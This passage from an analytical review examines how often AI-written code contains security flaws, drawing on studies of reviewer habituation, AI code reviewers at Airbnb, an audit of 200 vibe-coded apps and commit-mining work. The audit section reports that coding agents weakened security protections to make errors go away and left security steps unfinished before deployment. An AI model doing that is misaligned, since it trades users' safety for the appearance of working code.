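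No published experiment appears to have varied how often vulnerabilities occur in the code that people review, so the low-prevalence effect in code review remains a hypothesis. The effect may not carry over from visual search, because a screener makes hundreds of quick decisions about one kind of target, while a reviewer spends minutes or hours on a change and looks for many kinds of problem at once. Vulnerabilities have also always been rare in ordinary changes, so making them rarer may not make reviewers any less attentive to them.

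In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, some code reviewers who had missed a planted vulnerability found it after learning that the code contained one. Expecting a flaw may have helped them, but they also had a second chance to look.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience with these reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approvals of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and the rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more than the calendar date, which is evidence against the explanation that newer models simply wrote better code.

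The paper interprets this as habituation, a form of automation bias, and that may be right. But experienced users may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, leaving them less to criticise. The researchers didn't count the flaws in the approved changes, so they can't tell whether reviewers missed more flaws or had fewer to find.

Preventing a decline in attention could be difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. A company could try the same with code by planting known vulnerabilities in practice reviews, but its reviewers might then wrongly object to sound code more often.

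### How many flaws AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer is a code model that reads a change and comments on it. It should not get tired or bored, but the first products found very little. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a February 2025 preview of Copilot's review feature by submitting seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code as pull requests. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style, and none identified a critical vulnerability such as SQL injection.

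Copilot reviewed 1,011 files from WebGoat, a web application made deliberately vulnerable for teaching, and commented on one typing error. It reviewed another application twice, making no comments the first time and seven the second, a few of them related to security. Some of the pull requests contained an entire application, which is far more code than a normal change. Amro and Alalfi don't report a false-alarm rate or the comparison with CodeQL that they had planned.

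More recent models do much better. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three of them on real vulnerabilities at their employer, Airbnb. Outside researchers, hired testers and the company's security engineers had found these flaws in production code, and developers had since fixed them. The AI reviewer was given the pull request that introduced the flaw in one test, and searched the code as it stood just before the fix in the other. A second AI model judged whether acting on the reviewer's comments would have largely removed the known flaw.

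| Model | Found in the pull request (of 40) | Found in the existing code (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, most of the differences between models could be due to chance, except for GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and it might have favoured its own findings.

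Opus 4.7 did badly on pull requests largely because it examined so little code. In 12 of the 40 cases, it opened no other files and reported nothing. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new setting. The instructions for pull requests told the models to overlook theoretical problems if reporting them would create noise, while the instructions for existing code required a full audit. All three models examined at least about twice as much material in the audit. Instructions can therefore greatly affect how many problems an AI reviewer catches, just as they affect the code that an agent writes.

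The models also missed different flaws. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both read code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. GPT-5.5 identified the attack, but Sonnet described the code as an unconventional approach. GPT-5.5 three times reported nothing after reading a file that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, which Sonnet reliably flagged.

That last flaw is a fixed pattern, so a scanner with the right rule would flag it every time. But Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite earlier research in which language models reviewing code consistently found more security defects overall than the leading static analysis tools.

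### False alarms

The Airbnb study doesn't measure false alarms because its records contain only confirmed vulnerabilities. A comment that matches none of them may be mistaken or may identify a real flaw that nobody had reported. In one case, Sonnet missed the known flaw but reported missing permission checks in five related places, and all five reports could have been correct.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for reviews of general correctness, not security. Three Claude models reviewed plausible-looking patches, some correct and some wrong. They accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting. Some patches counted as wrong may have failed only because the tests required more than the task description did.

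As code gets safer, a larger share of a reviewer's warnings are false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer flags half of all vulnerable changes and 10% of sound ones. If 20 of 400 changes are vulnerable, it flags 10 of them and 38 sound changes, so about one warning in five is right. If a better model halves the number of vulnerable changes to 10, the reviewer flags five of them and 39 sound changes, so only about one warning in nine is right. Developers would then have more reason to ignore the warnings, even though the reviewer had not changed.

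### Replacing human review or adding to it

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over most reviewing, with human approval required only for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, whereas GitHub's review agent can approve changes.

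The Airbnb results are better evidence for adding AI reviewers than for replacing human reviewers with them. All the flaws in that study had reached production, so the company's checks at the time had failed to stop them. The 52.5% for GPT-5.5 is therefore roughly the share of missed flaws that an AI reviewer could have stopped if developers had acted on its comments. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which may be harder to detect.

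In the opening example, checks caught 30% of flaws, and 28% of the security-relevant code shipped with a flaw. Adding an AI reviewer that caught 52.5% of the remaining flaws would reduce that share to about 13%. A flawless code model with only the old checks would reduce it to 14%, because it can't prevent flaws in the developer's own code, which the reviewer can also catch. A reviewer with Opus 4.7's catch rate of 17.5% would reduce the share only to 23%.

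If the AI reviewer replaced the existing checks and caught the same share of all flaws, 19% of the code would ship with a flaw with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, and 33% with Opus 4.7. A company that replaced its reviewers with Opus 4.7 would end up with more flaws than before. Newer models may catch more, but the company would need to test them on its own past vulnerabilities to find out.

Adding an AI reviewer could also weaken human review. If developers take a lack of warnings as proof that a change is safe, they may stop looking for the flaws the AI misses. None of these studies measured how people reviewed code before and after an AI reviewer was added. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested models against a list of known flaws, without human reviewers.

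Saving human review for high-risk changes also requires someone to recognise which changes are risky. At Airbnb, missing permission checks often came from small edits that looked harmless, including the one-line changes that Opus 4.7 passed without opening another file. A rule that sent only large or obviously sensitive changes to a person would probably miss many of these edits.

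## Vulnerabilities found in repositories and deployed applications

Flaws that get past developers, reviewers and automatic checks end up in published software. Researchers have found many in AI-written code. In a sample of deployed vibe-coded applications, 91% had at least one. It is much harder to know whether such flaws are becoming rarer as models improve, mainly because researchers often can't tell which code a model wrote.

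### An audit of 200 live applications

The replay experiment by Deng and colleagues grew out of an audit of applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that turns descriptions into working applications. The researchers began with 74,800 GitHub repositories containing traces of either tool, such as a folder that Claude Code creates. They removed tutorials and projects that were very small, very large, or almost undocumented, which left 38,078 repositories.

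A project counted as vibe coded if its first commit was AI-marked and AI-marked commits made up at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its code. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days to build. Of the web applications, 984 were live on the internet, and the researchers audited a random 200.

Two coding agents, each run with two different sets of security instructions, examined every application. Their 11,150 reports overlapped heavily and described 2,125 distinct possible flaws. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless test attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers separately checked the code and the site for each of these, and confirmed the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable.

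The audit probably didn't miss many flaws of the kinds that human experts would find. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing new. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application.

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, with a median of six among those. The researchers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities Critical or High, the top two of four severity levels. The most common kind was broken access control, in which the application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or do something. It accounted for 28.6% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. One deployed application the researchers identified, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

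These ratings describe what an attacker could do. The study doesn't report how many people used each application, and a Critical flaw in one that nobody uses may never hurt anyone. The sample also covers only open-source projects.

The audit has no matched group of human-written applications, so it can't show that vibe coding made this software less secure. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that tracks web security risks, in which broken access control affects only 3.74% of applications. But they warn against comparing those figures directly with their own, because OWASP studied different software with different methods. Four AI audits and a manual check might also find flaws in most small web applications built by hand in a week. In the Gemini experiment, for example, nearly all the working programs that freelancers wrote without AI lacked protection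 against CSRF.

### Security rules that nobody stated

For each of the 1,186 flaws, two researchers read the code, its history and any comments, and worked out how the flaw had probably arisen.

| Cause | Flaws | Share of flaws | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rule that nobody stated | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Design meant only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Protection added in some places but not others | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
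| Protection weakened to fix an error | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| Security step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Unfinished task that the agent never returned to | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

*The severity figure for invented details follows from the other figures.*

Unstated rules include hashing passwords before storing them and checking permissions on the server. People rarely ask for these protections, and vibe-coded software often has no reviewer to add them later, so a model that added them unprompted could prevent many of the flaws in deployed vibe-coded software. In the replay experiment, flaws of this kind reappeared in 24% of baseline runs and 6% of runs prompted for production-ready code.

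However, the researchers had the code but not the conversations that produced it. The agent may have left out a protection that some users asked for, or followed other users' requests for something insecure. Deng and colleagues say they could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, so the nine cases in the table are probably an undercount.

Other flaws came from work an agent left unfinished. One application's sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and logged the visitor in without checking a password. The code contained a comment to add the check once the database could store passwords, but the application went live without it. Deng and colleagues propose blocking agents from finishing while known risks remain, which might have caught this flaw without a better model.

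Users caused or contributed to some of the flaws. One agent wrote database backups into the project folder and relied on the user to keep them private, but the user published them on GitHub with the rest of the project. A safer model might have excluded the files automatically or put them elsewhere.

### Per line, per application and in total

The same audit can make large applications look better or worse than small ones, depending on the measure.

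| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Flaws per application | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 32 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 0.67 | 4.31 | 336 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 0.53 | 6.28 | 521 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 0.22 | 12.38 | 297 |

*Totals follow from the number of applications and the average for each.*

The largest applications had about a quarter as many flaws per line as the smallest, but nearly six times as many per application. The lower rate per line doesn't necessarily mean the code was better, since large projects may contain more repetitive code that has little to do with security, and auditors may miss more flaws when they have more code to read.

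If better models lead people to build larger applications, flaws per line could fall while each application becomes easier to attack. At the rates in the table, moving from the second size group to the fourth would cut flaws per line by two thirds but nearly triple flaws per application. The total number of flaws also depends on how many applications people publish. Deng and colleagues cite a report that people were creating more than 100,000 applications a day on Lovable in early 2026.

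The share of applications with at least one vulnerability was 91%, and it could stay near that level even if the software became considerably safer. Suppose a better model had a 50% chance of preventing each flaw, independently of the others. The total number of flaws would fall by about half, but an application that would otherwise have six flaws would still have a 98% chance of having at least one.

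### Code with an explicit AI mark

Larger studies scan many repositories automatically, so they need a way to identify AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used explicit signs in a project's history, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or an account belonging to a coding agent. The study collected 302,579 such commits from 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects, covering five AI tools and code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted new warnings on the lines the commit had changed.

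About 1.7% of the commits introduced at least one security issue, for a total of 22,687 issues. In one Microsoft project, Copilot added code that pasted a user-supplied table name into an SQL query, much like the login function in the opening example. A maintainer replaced the code several weeks later.

The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This is weak evidence that AI makes projects less secure than people would, because new features add code, and new code usually has some flaws, whoever writes it. Liu and colleagues chose not to compare the commits with human-written ones because developers often use AI without leaving a mark, so unmarked commits would include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

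Of the issues the commits introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of each project. This figure covers issues of every type, and 89% of all the issues introduced were maintainability problems, such as unused variables, so it can't show how long vulnerabilities last. Issues also counted as gone if someone deleted the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

The marks are reliable when they exist. The researchers checked 99 commits by hand, and all of them carried a genuine sign of the AI tool named. The warnings are less reliable, since about 14% of a sample were false alarms. A marked commit may also contain code written by a person, who may have introduced some of the flaws.

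Missing marks are a bigger problem. In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) searched 321,080 commits in C and C++ projects and found AI marks on only 2.2%. Some of the unmarked commits were surely AI-written too, and the marked ones are not a random sample of AI-written commits. Agents that commit their own work usually sign it, whereas a developer who accepts Copilot's suggestions while typing leaves no trace. Studies of marked commits are therefore more representative of code written mostly by an agent than of code in which a developer edited each suggestion.

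In an older study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used code comments to identify AI-generated files. They searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". After filtering, they had 7,703 files in three programming languages, about nine tenths of them attributed to ChatGPT. They then excluded 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL found at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%).

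Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, although a developer may have pasted in one function and written the rest. The median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, so some flaws may well be in human-written code. A phrase like "use ChatGPT" could also describe a program that sends questions to ChatGPT, and they checked only a sample of the search results by hand. The true rate for AI-written code is above 12.1% if the mislabelled code is safer than the real AI-written code, and below 12.1% if it is less safe.

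The paper's figures for flaws per line are also doubtful. It reports one weakness per 1,739 lines in Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines in ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look much safer. But dividing the paper's own totals for lines by those for weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order.

All of this is consistent with the 91% from the audit by Deng and colleagues, because the median project they collected had 100 files. Even if only a few per cent of files have a flaw, most applications will have at least one.

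### Code that a classifier attributes to AI

*AI Code in the Wild* used a classifier that predicts from the code itself whether AI wrote it, so the study could include AI-written code that wasn't labeled as such. The researchers applied it to changes that leading GitHub projects made from January 2022 to mid-2025, and to code changes linked to CVEs. The classifier was right 71.8% of the time when tested on human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before code models existed, and on files that 11 models wrote for the test.

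The classifier's published error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, which is a serious problem for the main results. It attributed 25% of Java files and 27% of C files to AI, no more than would be expected if people had written all of them. On another measure, it attributed 60% to 68% of code to AI throughout 2022, although GitHub Copilot became generally available only in June of that year and ChatGPT was released near the end of the year.

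Classifier errors also make it hard to tell how many of the vulnerabilities came from AI. The paper attributes more than 75% of them to people and the rest to AI. But at its measured error rate, the classifier would have labeled about 29% of the vulnerable code as AI-written even if people had written all of it. The error rate on these projects may differ, because the test used much older human code, but the paper doesn't measure it.

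Wrong labels also tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote a tenth of all files, and that 10% of AI-written files and 5% of human-written files have a flaw. At the classifier's error rates, people would have written 78% of the files labelled AI. About 6.1% of the files labelled AI would have a flaw, compared with 5.2% of those labelled human, so a twofold difference would almost disappear. The paper's finding that AI and human vulnerabilities are about equally severe is therefore weak evidence that they are.

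Labelling errors can also make AI-written and human-written code look different when they aren't. According to the paper, attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-labelled vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-labelled ones. If the classifier tends to mistake regular, repetitive code for AI output, and web applications contain a lot of it, then mislabelled human-written web code would raise the AI figure. The paper's finding that AI-introduced defects last longer where review is shallow depends on the same labels.

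The paper and the audit also differ on which flaws are typical of AI. In *AI Code in the Wild*, problems with access control and permissions make up only 9.6% of the leading AI-labelled flaw types, whereas broken access control was the largest category in the audit. The classifier may partly explain this, but the software was also different. CVE-linked changes in open-source code include many libraries, which often have no user accounts, while most of the audited applications were websites built from scratch.

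### Tracing registered vulnerabilities back to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a system that starts from known vulnerabilities rather than from AI-written code. It collects public security advisories, including CVEs, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses the project's history to find the commit that last changed the faulty lines and checks it for signs of an AI tool. If there are any, the system uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability or only touched the same code.

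The group had confirmed 74 cases by March 2026 after scanning more than 43,000 advisories, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. A later version of the tracker, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases from 46,831 advisories through 24 March 2026. It rates 43 of the cases Critical or High. One of these is a flaw in how the program MyTube registered passkeys, a replacement for passwords, which let someone without an account gain administrator powers.

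The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, but that percentage doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the system could trace, so it never examined the origin of the rest. Many of the flaws it did trace may have come from AI-written code that was not marked as such. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, says the cases are a lower bound and not a ratio, and that the remaining advisories are not known to be human-written.

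Even a complete count of AI-caused vulnerabilities would not give a flaw rate for AI-written code, because nobody has measured how much AI-written code the same projects contain. The count is a lower bound only if the confirmed cases are correct, and the group acknowledges that the model checking them may sometimes be wrong.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The estimate is based on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers removed most of the marks left by AI tools, so the group could confirm only about 20 cases there. The estimate is plausible but rough, because other projects may remove these marks less often. OpenClaw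 also accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases, so its practices strongly affect the total.

Claude Code appears in more of the cases than any other tool. Zhao says this is mostly because Claude Code always leaves a signature, so the count can't show that its code is less secure than Copilot's.

### Whether flaws have become rarer

None of these studies shows that flaws per unit of code fell as models improved. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the tracker's monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, but this is weak evidence of a change in code quality because people were also publishing more AI-written code. According to Zhao, Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public GitHub commits in February.

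Liu and colleagues report the number of issues and the number of marked commits in each period, which allows a rough correction for the growing amount of code.

| Time since the commit | Marked commits | Issues introduced | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 1.22 |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 1.57 |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 1.39 |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 1.64 |

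*Issues of every type. The last column follows from the two before it.*

New issues rose by 118% between the last two periods, mostly because the number of commits rose by 85%. Issues per commit rose by 18%, so there is no sign that code was getting cleaner. But this rise is poor evidence that code was getting worse, because security issues are only about one in twenty of the total, and later commits may have been larger, which would raise issues per commit even if issues per line fell. A change in the mix of tools could also raise the average, since commits marked as Claude's had 1.95 issues each and Copilot's had 1.3.

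*AI Code in the Wild* also reports that the rate of AI-introduced vulnerabilities fell from about 25% to 12% during the first half of 2022, reached a low at the end of 2024 and rose sharply in 2025. This rate appears to be AI's share of all vulnerabilities rather than the number of flaws in a given amount of AI-written code, so it could rise simply because AI was writing more. The paper also contradicts itself. It reports that AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every programming language, but also that AI's share of fixes was consistently higher through 2022 and for most of 2023.

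Both series also end too early to test the most recent models. *AI Code in the Wild* stops in mid-2025, and Liu and colleagues' data stop in March 2026. Anthropic's models improved greatly on security in SusVibes only after Claude Opus 4.6, so a fall in vulnerabilities in the field data before then would have been surprising.

Differences between projects could easily hide the improvement a better model might bring. In the *LLMVul* collection, at least two of three automatic checks flagged 7.2% of 21,430 AI-marked functions as vulnerable. The flagged share was only 3.4% in Serial Studio, which supplied 29% of the functions, but 20% in nature, a programming-language project. If a few more projects like nature had joined the collection in one year, the overall rate would have risen without any change in the models. Farhad and Dass record the date and AI tool for every function up to September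 2026, so other researchers could reduce much of this problem by looking for trends within single projects.

The people who use the models may also change. If better models let beginners build applications that handle payments or medical records, the average application will have more ways to go wrong, even if the model makes fewer mistakes on a given task.

Recent code looks safer than it is because vulnerabilities take time to find. If people find 5% of the remaining vulnerabilities in a program each month, they will have found about 10% of the original total after two months and 46% after a year. Code written two months ago would therefore have less than a quarter as many known vulnerabilities as equally flawed code written a year ago. Comparing models by their records in the CVE register would then make a new model look much safer than an older one even if their code was equally flawed.

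Better tools for finding vulnerabilities, by contrast, raise yearly counts. If they doubled the monthly discovery rate to 10%, people would find 72% of the vulnerabilities within a year instead of 46%. The register would grow faster even though the software was no worse, and the software would become safer if people fixed what they found.

A repeated audit would avoid both timing problems, because the auditors could examine old and new applications at the same time with the same tools. Deng and colleagues' method would work for this if the researchers knew which model had built each application and compared applications of similar size and purpose. They would also need to audit the first published version of each application, since builders have had more time to fix older ones.
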